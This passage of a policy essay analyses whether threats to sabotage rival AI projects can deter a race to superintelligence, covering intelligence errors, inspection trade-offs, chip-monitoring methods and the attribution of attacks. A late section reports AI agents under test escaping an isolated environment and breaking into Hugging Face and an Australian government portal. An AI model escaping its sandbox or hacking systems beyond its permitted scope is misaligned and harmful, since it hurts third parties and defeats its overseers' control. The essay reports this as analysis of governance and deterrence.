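The rival could wait for a second source. If that source is as good as the first and independent of it, two alarms raise the chance that the project is real to 88 per cent. But both would go off for only 64 per cent of real projects, and the leader could finish its work or fortify its data centres while the rival waits. Acting on one alarm will often mean striking too early, but waiting for two makes it more likely that the rival strikes too late or not at all. The two sources may also be less independent than they look, for example if both rely on the same defector.

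Weak evidence also changes what the leader should do. As before, the leader should hold back only if racing has at least an 88 per cent chance of provoking an attack. If the rival attacks on every alarm and never gets a false one, it must detect a race at least 88 per cent of the time to deter the leader. With a 10 per cent rate of false alarms, the leader may be attacked even if it holds back. That risk lowers its expected payoff from holding back by 1.6 and raises the required detection rate to 93 per cent. The intelligence service in the example has a detection rate of only 80 per cent, so the leader should still race, even though the service's alarms are reliable enough to justify an attack.

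### Can knowing more make a race more dangerous?

Better intelligence about rival projects would help with all of this. But governments also want to know how capable their rivals are, and that knowledge can make them more reckless.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to that team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

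In a race between two teams, a team that knows only its own capability sets its safety at that capability divided by 1 + e, up to a maximum of 1. If both teams know both capabilities, the winner's safety depends on its lead in capability and equals that lead divided by e, again up to 1.

Suppose two teams are bitter enemies, with e at 1 and capabilities of 2.8 and 2.6. If each knows only its own capability, both feel secure enough to be completely safe. If each also knows the other's, the stronger team cuts its safety to 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. The effect reverses if the capabilities are 1.5 and 0.2. The stronger team then runs a 25 per cent risk when it knows only its own capability, and no risk when it knows how far ahead it is. The next table averages over all possible capabilities, using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

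| Enmity and range of capability | Nobody knows any team's capability, even their own | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Total ignorance is the safest condition in both rows, and Armstrong and colleagues find that this holds generally. But it is not much use as advice, because leading developers now know more about their own capability than the model's ignorant teams do. Armstrong and colleagues argued that teams might not know their own capability because, in 2013, nobody knew how hard AI was or which methods would work. The comparison that matters now is between the last two columns, and which of those is safer depends on the parameter values. Openness is safer than secrecy when enmity is lower and cutting corners makes more difference to who wins.

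The rule that the highest score always wins makes a close race especially dangerous, because the slightest bit of extra haste can decide it. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. If two states have performance levels k₁ and k₂ (capability minus safety, as before), the first wins with probability

exp(m·k₁) ÷ [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)].

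The "decisiveness" of the race is m. If two states are equally capable and one cuts its safety from 1 to 0.5 while the other stays fully safe, the less safe state wins 62 per cent of the time when m is 1 and 95 per cent of the time when m is 6. In the paper's plotted example, which has high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above 6. Below that, states that learn they are closely matched have less reason to take risks, and the benefit of learning that they are far apart outweighs the harm of learning that they are close.

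The value of m for superintelligence is hard to estimate, but it may well rise as the goal gets closer. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the United States knew enough to forecast how long the work would take, and it spent heavily on building the bomb. If AI follows the same pattern, publishing information about capabilities would be safest early in the race and most dangerous near the end, when rivals would most want it.

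Their other historical cases are suggestive, though they illustrate the model more than they test it. Washington learned from the launch of Sputnik in 1957 that it was narrowly behind, and hurried its own satellite programme. In the missile race, however, Moscow boasted about weapons it didn't have. The United States thought it was far behind and built up quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4.

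Both models assume that the loser suffers from a disaster as much as the winner does and that it can't attack. The second assumption is a serious limitation. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a state that learns it is hopelessly behind tends to give up, which makes the race safer. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that a country like Russia might instead prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. Enmity may also matter. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model, finds that a moderately hostile state that is behind leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up, but Emery-Xu and colleagues report that with high enmity a larger gap makes the race riskier.

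So ideally each government would learn whether its rival was keeping to agreed limits, but learn little about how close the rival was to winning.

### Inspections that help the enemy aim

That kind of inspection is hard to arrange. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring under any agreement to limit weapons has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather use what it has learned to attack or build up its own forces. They call this tension the transparency–security trade-off.

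Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, their condition for deterring cheating is

[q + t(1 − q)] × R ≥ q × N − k.

Here q is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period, and t is the chance that the monitor catches an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. R is the most the other side can offer for compliance, N is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapons than if it were punished, and k is the cost of the effort. The left side is what the cheat expects to lose, and the right side is what it expects to gain.

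If R is 50, N is 100 and k is 2, the monitor needs to catch 20 per cent of efforts in each period when q is 20 per cent, and 60 per cent when q is 40 per cent. If inspections thorough enough to catch more than half would also reveal enough to make an attack tempting, an agreement is possible only in the first case. A faster automated research loop would push states towards the second case, because cheating would succeed sooner.

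Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections had no military side effects, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because inspectors could watch everything. This result assumes that monitoring never raises false alarms. They note that a modest rate of false alarms wouldn't change their results much, but a higher rate would make agreements harder to sustain, since a state may be punished even if it complies.

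Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because nobody could hide a ship that took years to build in an open yard. But they failed to limit aircraft. Civilian factories could switch to making bombers, so only intrusive inspections could have verified a limit, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how badly prepared it was.

In the 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of Soviet missile sites, then realized that it couldn't tolerate the same inspections at home. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles became possible once negotiators had a narrower method, a sensor at the gate of a missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the others.

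Iraq is the most worrying case. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Washington took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Because American intelligence agencies expected Iraq to be good at hiding the programmes, they concluded, almost entirely from presumption, that the programmes were continuing.

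That reasoning is defensible. If spies have only a 20 per cent chance of finding a programme, hearing nothing should lower a 50 per cent suspicion only to 44 per cent. But silence can't reassure a government that reasons this way, and the other side may not be able to risk the inspections that would. Coe and Vaynman claim that the 2003 war would have been avoided without this trade-off, but no one can know that, since Washington may have had other reasons to invade. Their explanation of Saddam's behaviour is more persuasive.

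Other countries can watch a large data centre being built, but it is harder for them to tell what its chips are doing, because the same chips can answer customers' questions or train a dangerous model. A limit on the number of chips could therefore rely more on satellites and spies, while a limit on automated research would need inspectors or monitoring devices inside the building. That access would bring them close to trade secrets and model weights, and would reveal where the power and cooling systems were and how to damage them.

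MAIM makes the trade-off worse because each side has announced that it may sabotage the other's data centres. Anything an inspector learns about a building's weak points makes an attack more likely to succeed. In the earlier example, raising the chance of success from 40 to 60 per cent was enough to make the leader give up racing, so defenders of MAIM might welcome the increase. But the leader would know this too and would have a good reason to keep the inspectors out.

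### What could inspectors verify in 2025 and 2026?

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: checking what known chips are doing, tracking new chips as they leave the factory, and finding hidden chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous projects come to need less computing power.

Satellites can reliably find facilities that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI, looking only for large sites, located the facilities that house 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but ownership doesn't reveal a chip's location. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

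A search for hidden clusters can produce far more false alarms than real finds. Suppose one of 10,000 candidate buildings contains a hidden cluster, and a survey wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. The survey will produce about 200 false alarms and find at most one cluster. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore suggests combining satellite and infrared images with inspections of suspicious sites. If an inspector can visit first, a false alarm leads to a wasted trip instead of an attack. Records from the suppliers of specialized data-centre parts could narrow the search, and inspectors could compare a building with its plans to look for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites.

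Declared chips are easier to check in some respects. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how inspectors could count chips by their unique identifiers and compare a building's electricity use with what those chips should need. If the building uses much more, it may contain undeclared chips. Neither check shows what the chips are computing.

Electrical measurements can also help show whether a chip is running forbidden training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. He trained a detector only on permitted work and had it flag anything different. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours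 of permitted work.

These are impressive results for a device that sits outside the chip and doesn't need to read its data. But one false alarm in 8.8 hours on a single chip would become more than 1,100 an hour across 10,000 chips if each behaved the same way, so a real system would have to combine signals from many chips before raising an alarm. Kimpson used a small model and didn't test an operator who kept adapting to the detector. He also found that the detector could miss training without any sign of a fault if the original recordings of permitted work were incomplete or corrupt, so somebody would have to supervise those recordings.

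A larger gap separates this test from the usual red line. The detector distinguishes training a model from running one, but an automated research loop involves both, and the AI researchers in it would be running models, as customers do. Even a perfect detector of training wouldn't show whether a person or an AI had decided what to train.

Finding that out would require inspecting the data going in and out of the chips, which also contains the secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" that would capture a cluster's network traffic so that both sides could verify it later. The device is so far only a schematic design. Other proposals would put a tamper-proof processor beside each AI chip to record how much computing the chip did and what data it used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews many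 such ideas and reports that no prototype exists for one of the most ambitious, which would require several parties to approve a training run cryptographically before it could start.

Like the sensor at the missile factory, these devices are meant to confirm one fact and reveal nothing else. If they worked, they would ease the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. But the two sides would still have to trust the device, or an outside body that ran it, and Iraq had good reason to distrust its inspectors. Until such devices work, it may be most practical to switch off chips that nobody can verify, as the treaty proposal recommends.

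### Threats that need the openness they are meant to win

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections, instead of relying on espionage alone. Abecassis thinks this is circular. A state threatens to attack if its rival crosses a red line, but it can't tell whether the rival has crossed it without the inspections that the threat is supposed to secure. He sees one way out: threatening things the state can already see, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI, until the rival agrees to inspections. He calls this blackmail, says it seems unprecedented, and warns that states would have to scrutinize any openness they obtained this way.

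Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can start with what each state can find out by itself and later develop into a system of verification. They argue that well-resourced governments can already see a good deal because security at most AI companies is remarkably lax. They add that states won't hurry to set up inspections without a strong reason, and that mutual threats would give them one.

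This answer is reasonable if espionage is good enough at the start. Espionage was good enough for battleships and may be for very large data centres, but it wasn't for Iraq's weapons programmes. A research loop inside a company that has tightened its security could be just as hard to see. Spying on a company may also lead it to tighten its security, so the first stage might not last long enough to reach the second.

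But the threat can create some demand for openness even without accurate information. In the earlier example, an innocent leader loses 1.6 on average from false alarms, so it should accept any inspection that would clear its name and lose it less than that. A leader with a forbidden project wouldn't accept an inspection that was likely to expose it. The circle could therefore break without anyone crossing a red line, because innocent states would want to avoid being attacked by mistake.

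That only works if inspections do little harm to an innocent leader. If they expose a data centre to sabotage, an innocent leader may refuse too, and the rival then has to decide what the refusal means. Suppose the rival initially puts the chance of guilt at 10 per cent and a guilty leader always refuses. If one innocent leader in ten would refuse, a refusal raises the chance of guilt to 53 per cent. If half of them would, it raises the chance to only 18 per cent. In the example, only the first figure justifies an attack.

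## Does deterrence work if nobody can tell who attacked?

When an AI project fails, its owners have to work out whether somebody sabotaged it and, if so, who. Attribution means identifying the attacker with enough confidence to act. Wildeford and Delaney see poor attribution as a weakness of MAIM because an AI-assisted hacker can imitate another country's code and habits, and a swarm of AI agents may have no clear operator to punish. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the risk of sabotage deters a state anyway.

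Whether attribution matters depends on what a state is trying to do.

| What a state wants to do | Must the leader know it was attacked? | Must the leader know who attacked? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop or delay the leader's project | No | No |
| Warn the leader by damaging its project | Yes | Usually |
| Negotiate a halt after an attack | Yes | Yes |
| Make saboteurs fear punishment | Yes | Yes |

Hendrycks and Khoja are right about the first row, but their proposal also relies on the second and third. They want to use mild sabotage to warn the leader that it has gone too far, but the leader is most likely to mistake the mildest rungs of the escalation ladder for bad luck. For more than a year while the Stuxnet worm was wrecking centrifuges at Natanz, the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or saboteurs at home. The worm did its damage, but Iran couldn't have learned from it which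 activities its enemies would tolerate.

A saboteur could solve this by privately claiming responsibility and proving it with details only the attacker would know, but it would then lose the protection of anonymity. A state might also claim an attack it never made. Delaney suggests China could say it had planted malicious code in an American model, which might stop Washington from trusting the model with military work.

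Poor attribution also changes who should fear a war. In the earlier sabotage game, a rival with a 40 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent risk of war did not attack, because its expected gain was 20 and its expected loss was 22. This calculation assumed that the leader would retaliate against the right country.

| How the leader responds to sabotage | Risk of war for the saboteur | Risk of war for the leader | Saboteur's gain and loss | Leader's gain and loss from racing | Result |
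|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the right culprit | 10% | 10% | 20 against 22 | 18 against 24 | No attack, leader races |
| Sometimes blames an innocent state | 6% | 10% | 20 against 14 | 18 against 24 | Leader holds back |
| Rarely retaliates because it can't tell | 2% | 2% | 20 against 6 | 18 against 8 | Rival attacks, leader races anyway |

In the middle row, MAIM works because the leader might blame the wrong country. The saboteur can expect someone else to take some of the blame, while the leader still risks a war, possibly with an innocent country. In the last row, anonymity makes the threat of sabotage very credible but removes much of the leader's reason to heed it. So Hendrycks and Khoja's reply is sound when sabotage is very likely to succeed. Otherwise, deterrence depends partly on the leader's fear of war, which depends on whom the leader would blame.

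### How one attacker gives cover to another

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a victim with several possible attackers. At most one gets an opportunity to attack, and each privately knows how much it would gain. The victim sees a signal, which stands for all its evidence, such as the systems the attacker chose, the location of the servers and the style of the code. The signal can suggest an attack when there was none (a false alarm), fail to reveal a real attack (a detection failure) or point to the wrong attacker (misidentification).

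Set the harm that retaliation does to an attacker at 1, and the victim's cost of hitting an innocent state also at 1. The two sides then follow these rules:

- An attacker attacks if its gain is larger than the amount by which attacking raises its chance of suffering retaliation.
- The victim retaliates if the chance that the suspect is guilty is above 1 − y, where y is what the victim gains by retaliating.

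In this model, "deterrence" means deterring sabotage. When it weakens, the leader suffers more attacks, and a rival's threat to seriously damage the leader's project becomes more believable.

Suppose the leader is the United States and y is 0.25, so Washington retaliates only when it is at least 75 per cent sure who attacked. Suppose also that China and Russia are the only suspects, and that investigators blame the right one 80 per cent of the time.

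| China's attacks | Russia's attacks | Attacks that investigators blame on Russia | Share that Russia carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 8 Russian, 2 Chinese | 80% |
| 20 | 10 | 8 Russian, 4 Chinese | 67% |
| 20 | 15 | 12 Russian, 4 Chinese | 75% |

If both countries attack equally often, Washington retaliates when the evidence points to Russia. If China then doubles its attacks, the same evidence is no longer enough. Russia can attack 50 per cent more often before Washington regains the 75 per cent confidence it needs to retaliate, even though neither Russia's motives nor the investigators' skill has changed. Baliga and colleagues find that, in general, when one attacker becomes more aggressive, none of the others attacks less and they often attack more. This increase is limited because suspicion of each country depends on how aggressive it is relative to the others. If Russia became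 as aggressive as China, it would be as suspect as it was at the start.

Russia can benefit without disguising itself, but it can also pose as another country. American officials say that Russian military intelligence attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. When the model is extended so that one attacker can imitate others, that attacker prefers to imitate states that are already aggressive and whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, because a victim readily believes the evidence against them.

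For this reason, attackers have long found it convenient to pose as China. In the early 2000s, hackers stole Army helicopter specifications and Air Force flight-planning software from American military networks in a series of intrusions known as Titan Rain. The intrusions were traced to Chinese addresses, but the United States didn't retaliate, which Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* attributes to the difficulty of identifying the attacker. MAIM would make posing as another state easier, because a state that has announced it will sabotage dangerous AI projects becomes the obvious suspect whenever one fails. A third state could then attack with less fear of blame.

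### When better evidence leads to more attacks

Contrary to intuition, some improvements in a victim's ability to detect attacks and identify attackers lead to more attacks in the model. Other improvements either help or do no harm, including having fewer false alarms and detecting more attacks whose source is easy to identify.

In one example by Baliga and colleagues, Iran faces attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only when it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. At first it fails to detect a third of all attacks. Half of the Saudi attacks it detects look Israeli, but no Israeli attack looks Saudi. Israel takes 80 per cent of its opportunities to attack, and Saudi Arabia takes 50 per cent.

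Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but these appear to come from Saudi Arabia. Evidence against Saudi Arabia is now unreliable, so Iran stops retaliating against it, and Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity. Many of the attacks that appear to come from Israel are then Saudi, so Iran stops retaliating against Israel as well. Israel and Saudi Arabia both end up attacking whenever they can, even though Iran now detects more attacks.

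For an AI developer, the equivalent would be new monitoring software that detects tampering but provides little evidence of who did it. The example is too pessimistic here, because the model treats detection only as a basis for retaliation. A developer that finds tampering can also restore a clean copy of its AI system, which makes the sabotage less effective whether or not anyone is punished.

Very good evidence can also weaken deterrence. Suppose North Korea is the only possible attacker and the United States retaliates if it is at least 50 per cent sure. Suspicious traffic from North Korean servers follows 75 per cent of attacks, but it also appears in 25 per cent of cases without an attack. North Korea attacks at a quarter of its opportunities. American analysts then discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, which they find after a quarter of attacks. They are certain when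 they find it, but suspicious traffic without the snippet is now more likely to be a false alarm, so they are less willing to act on it. As a result, North Korea attacks at a third of its opportunities instead of a quarter.

A victim would do better if it could commit in advance to retaliating selectively, rather than after every attack. In another of the paper's examples, the best commitment changes the chance of retaliation from 50 per cent to 75 per cent after clear evidence and to zero after ambiguous evidence. Because the stronger threat after clear evidence deters many attacks, a larger share of the ambiguous signals are false alarms. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) likewise recommends that the United States retaliate aggressively when the origin of an attack is clear and hold back when it isn't.

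Baliga and colleagues' result about weapons is less reassuring for MAIM. In their 2020 model, adding a more destructive means of retaliation never weakens deterrence, but adding a milder one can, because a victim unsure who attacked is tempted to use it instead of the stronger one. Saboteurs might therefore have less to fear if the leader retaliated with the improved cyber weapons that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend. But the model leaves out much of the danger of escalation. Baliga and colleagues acknowledge, for instance, that it can't account for the consequences of making nuclear first use seem normal.

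### More than two players

The sabotage game had only one rival. Suppose instead that the leader faces three rivals, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of sabotaging its project. The chance that at least one sabotages it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent.

Whether that is enough to stop the leader depends on the number of rivals. The starting values of the earlier game gave each attack a 60 per cent chance of success and a 5 per cent chance of starting a war. With those values, racing is still worth about 3 to a leader with three such rivals, but about −4 to a leader with four, who should therefore hold back. These figures assume that the attacks succeed, or lead to war, independently of one another.

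The same arithmetic applies to mistakes. If each rival has a 5 per cent chance each year of wrongly concluding that the leader has crossed a red line, the chance that at least one of three rivals does so is 14 per cent in a year and 54 per cent over five years. Adding the fourth rival, the one that made the leader hold back, raises the yearly figure to 19 per cent. Obeying the rules therefore protects the leader less as the number of rivals grows.

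But the rivals may not act independently. If all three relied on the same intelligence and the same judgement about the risk of war, they would attack together or not at all, and the chance of sabotage would stay at 30 per cent. Each might also leave the dangerous work to another rival. Suppose one attack achieves as much as several, and each rival gains 30 if anyone attacks but loses 12 if it is the one to attack. A lone rival would certainly attack. Two rivals that behave alike would each have a 60 per cent chance of attacking, because the 40 per cent chance that the other won't attack is then just enough to justify the loss. The chance of at least one attack therefore falls from 100 per cent with one rival to 84 per cent with two and 75 per cent with three.

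Russia is the most obvious third player. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that American promises to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure it, and an agreement between Washington and Beijing wouldn't necessarily bind it. If a Russian attack crippled an American data centre during talks with China, Washington might blame Beijing and walk out.

Allies also have a motive for sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja note that even the leader's friends would be gravely concerned about an automated AI research loop, because a loss of control would threaten them too. An ally that resorted to sabotage would be very hard to catch. If China launches 20 attacks for every one by the ally, and investigators again choose correctly between the two suspects 80 per cent of the time, they will be right in only 17 per cent of the cases where they blame the ally, and the leader would probably conclude that China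 had framed the ally.

Smaller powers, criminals and amateurs may lack the means to stop a superintelligence project, but they can start a crisis. In 1998, as the United States prepared for possible military action over weapons inspections in Iraq, the Pentagon found that hackers had broken into its networks through Abu Dhabi. It suspected Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. A state can also hire outsiders. One of Delaney's examples is China secretly paying American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or damage a data centre's connection to the grid.

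Private companies complicate deterrence further, because their governments don't direct most of what they do. In 2010, Richard Clarke and Robert Knake proposed holding governments responsible for any cyberattack that comes from their territory. This would give a government a strong reason to supervise its AI companies. But Baliga and colleagues object that a server's location is weak evidence of who controls it. The rule would also encourage anyone who wanted to start a fight between two countries to rent computers in one and use them to attack the other.

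### Accidents that look like attacks

A state that suspects sabotage also has to rule out ordinary failure. Training a large model involves thousands of chips running for weeks, and some of them break. Meta reported in 2024 that training of its largest Llama 3 model was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Faulty hardware caused most of the interruptions.

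If such failures happen at random, the total for a period like that would typically vary by about 20 in either direction. A saboteur who caused one extra failure every three days would add only 18, which nobody could confidently tell from chance but which would barely slow the project. Doubling the number of failures would do real harm, but the engineers would know something was wrong, even if they suspected a bad batch of chips. Sabotage that corrupts the model without stopping the run could be both harmful and hard to notice.

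A leader that expects sabotage may also mistake ordinary faults for it. If sabotage causes 2 per cent of serious failures, and investigators correctly identify 90 per cent of sabotage cases and 90 per cent of accidents, only about 16 per cent of their sabotage findings will be correct.

Accidents involving AI may also become more common as companies connect it to more systems. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects damaging incidents to become a normal part of life. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend tightly on one another, however good the safety devices. In the attribution model, more frequent accidents act like more frequent false alarms, making victims slower to retaliate and sabotage safer for the attacker.

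### What could anyone have known in July 2026?

An AI company can even attack someone without knowing it. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, the agents escaped from a test environment meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) reports that the company used its own AI tools to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and traced the attack to an autonomous system of agents, but didn't know which model was behind them. The company thought it might be a commercial model with its safeguards broken, or a freely available one without any, according to ETV Bharat's *Hugging Face Confirms AI Agent-Driven Data Breach, Sparking Cyber Guardrails Debate* (2026). Its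 chief executive, Clément Delangue, came closer to identifying the source, judging from the agent's sophistication that the attack came from a leading AI laboratory.

OpenAI did not know who was responsible either. Willison writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask about the breach. On 19 July, OpenAI began investigating an attack by its agents on its own internal systems. The next day it asked Hugging Face to help cancel stolen passwords and keys it had found in the investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realized that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

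If the victim had been a state's AI laboratory, it would have had the same evidence between 16 and 20 July. The intruder was highly capable, and nobody had claimed responsibility. A Hugging Face co-founder later said that the intruder had also browsed cybersecurity datasets instead of looking for anything a human thief could sell, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

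Suppose the government's analysts initially put the chance that a foreign state was responsible at 60 per cent, with 35 per cent for criminals and 5 per cent for a company's accident. They think evidence like this would follow half of state attacks, 5 per cent of criminal ones and 80 per cent of accidents. They should then raise their estimate for a foreign state to 84 per cent, which is more than enough to retaliate in the earlier example. A foreign state remains the most likely culprit even though the evidence fits an accident best, because the analysts thought an accident so unlikely at the start.

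After July 2026, analysts should give more weight to the possibility of an accident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during testing. If analysts start with a 50 per cent chance that a state was responsible, 30 per cent that criminals were and 20 per cent that it was an accident, the same evidence raises the chance of a state attack to only 59 per cent, which is too low to retaliate. That makes a war by mistake less likely. It also helps real saboteurs, because their attacks can now be mistaken for accidents by careless AI companies, much as Russia's could be mistaken for those of an aggressive China in the earlier example.

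Asking the other side wouldn't have settled who was responsible. If a foreign government had asked Washington on 17 July whether an American company was responsible, and Washington had asked OpenAI, the company could have honestly denied it and been wrong. In another case, OpenAI took much longer to find out what had happened. One of its agents gained access to an Australian government portal in June, but OpenAI learned of this only in August and told the government in September. If Australian officials had noticed the intrusion in July and asked OpenAI about it, the company couldn't have explained it.

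The Hugging Face case counts against Wildeford and Delaney's suggestion that attacks by AI systems might be impossible to attribute. The swarm had an operator, and the victim knew who it was about ten days after the attack because the two companies shared information. Some details took longer. On 30 July, Hugging Face was still correcting what it had said about the role of outside organisations, according to Dubach in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. A state that had deliberately sabotaged a rival's project would have no reason to share information, and a state whose agents had done it by accident might struggle to convince anyone that it was an accident.

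A victim can often wait that long. Retaliation in September may deter future attacks about as well as retaliation in July, and the evidence may be better by then. A rival deciding whether to sabotage a fast-moving project has less time. If the project is moving at ten times today's pace, a ten-day delay gives the leader what would now be more than three months of progress. But if the leader expected another attack within days, it could no longer wait for better evidence and might strike its main suspect to prevent that attack.

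## How can a state make its threats and its promises believable?

A state's threats and promises are weak evidence of what it will do, because it can make them whether or not it means them, just as a government accused of sabotage will deny it whether or not it is guilty. Deterring a race depends on both threats and promises. The leader has to believe that racing will provoke an attack and that holding back won't leave it worse off. The rival has to believe that it can tolerate a permitted project without ending up at the leader's mercy.

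A threat gives the other side no reason to comply if it expects to suffer either way. With the starting values of the sabotage game, racing under sabotage was worth −4 to the leader. Being attacked after holding back would be worth −16, counting the lost work and the risk of war. The leader should therefore hold back only if it thinks the chance of being attacked anyway is below 25 per cent.

### Why words alone fail

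In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states ever fight, since war is costly and there is almost always a settlement that both would prefer. One of his answers is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has reasons to lie about them. If the leader slowed down whenever a rival announced that it would fight, every rival would make the announcement, even one that would never fight, and the leader would learn nothing from it. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk.

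Fearon gives an example from July 1914. Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but three days earlier Germany's secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", so the warning had little effect in Berlin.

States may also hide their strength. Before the war of 1904, Russia refused to compromise with Japan because it was almost certain it would win. Japan had far better intelligence, and its chief of staff put the odds of winning at fifty-fifty. Sharing what it knew might have made Russia more willing to compromise, but it would also have helped Russia prepare. A saboteur with secret access to the leader's data centres faces the same choice. Proving its access would make its threat more believable but would also show the leader what to repair.

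### Tying hands and sinking costs

A costly signal is an action that conveys a state's intentions because a state with other intentions would lose too much by taking it. Fearon distinguished two kinds, which Patell and Guest apply to AI. A state ties its hands when it ensures that it will be worse off later if it breaks its word, for example by making a public vow that voters will remember. It sinks costs when it accepts a loss now, whatever it does later. Mobilizing an army does some of both, because it costs money immediately and makes fighting more attractive afterwards.

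Tying hands can turn an empty threat into a real one. In one of the earlier cases, sabotage had a 40 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent risk of war, and the rival didn't attack because it would have gained 20 and lost 22. Suppose the rival's government had publicly promised to attack and would lose 3 in reputation by backing down. Attacking would then gain it 23, including the reputation it kept, against the same loss of 22, so it would attack. The leading state would hold back, because racing under attack would gain it 18 and lose it 24.

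If the rival had spent 3 beforehand instead, its final choice would be the same, because the money would be gone whether or not it attacked. A sunk cost helps only by showing the leader what kind of rival it faces. At the starting values of a 60 per cent chance of success and a 5 per cent risk of war, a rival that would lose 100 under the leader's domination would attack, and would still lose 32 on average. A rival that would lose only 30 would accept the race instead, and would lose 15 on average. If some visible expense would persuade the leader to stop, the first rival would spend up to 32 and the second at most 15. Spending 20 would therefore prove that the rival feared domination enough to attack.

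Leaders can tie their hands at home only if someone there can punish them for backing down. Fearon notes that a perfectly secure leadership would instead have to stake its international reputation, spend money or accept the risks of limited fighting. Chinese leaders may therefore have fewer ways than American leaders to make a public threat believable, although nationalist opinion could make it hard for Chinese leaders to back down too.

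### The threat that leaves something to chance

A threat is hard to believe when carrying it out would hurt the state making it more than giving in would. In the starting example, war would cost each side 200, and the rival expects to lose only 50 if the leader races unopposed, so nobody would believe that the rival would start a war on purpose. Thomas Schelling's solution, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), was a threat that leaves something to chance. A state threatens to create a situation in which war might break out even though neither side wants it. Schelling's threat works like that of a climber roped to another near a cliff. A threat to jump wouldn't be credible, because both would fall, but the climber can credibly threaten to move closer to the edge, where both might slip.

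A rival could do this by putting its missile forces on alert, or by letting junior commanders decide when to launch cyberattacks. For the rival in the example, losing 50 is as bad as a 25 per cent chance of war. The leader expects to gain only 30 from racing, so it should tolerate a risk of up to 15 per cent. If both sides know this, the leader should give way first. The rival should give way first if the leader values dominance at more than 100 instead of 60, or if the leader fears that the rival will win the race once the leader stops. But each side may think it is the more determined one, and then neither gives way and the risk keeps rising.

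### Does sabotage send a message?

Hendrycks and Khoja want each step up the escalation ladder to show that the rival is willing to go further. An attack that nobody notices can't do this, as the wrecked centrifuges at Natanz showed. Even if the leader recognizes the sabotage and knows who was responsible, it still has to judge whether the rival would escalate further. In the next example, the leader initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the rival is resolute, meaning that it would attack openly if necessary.

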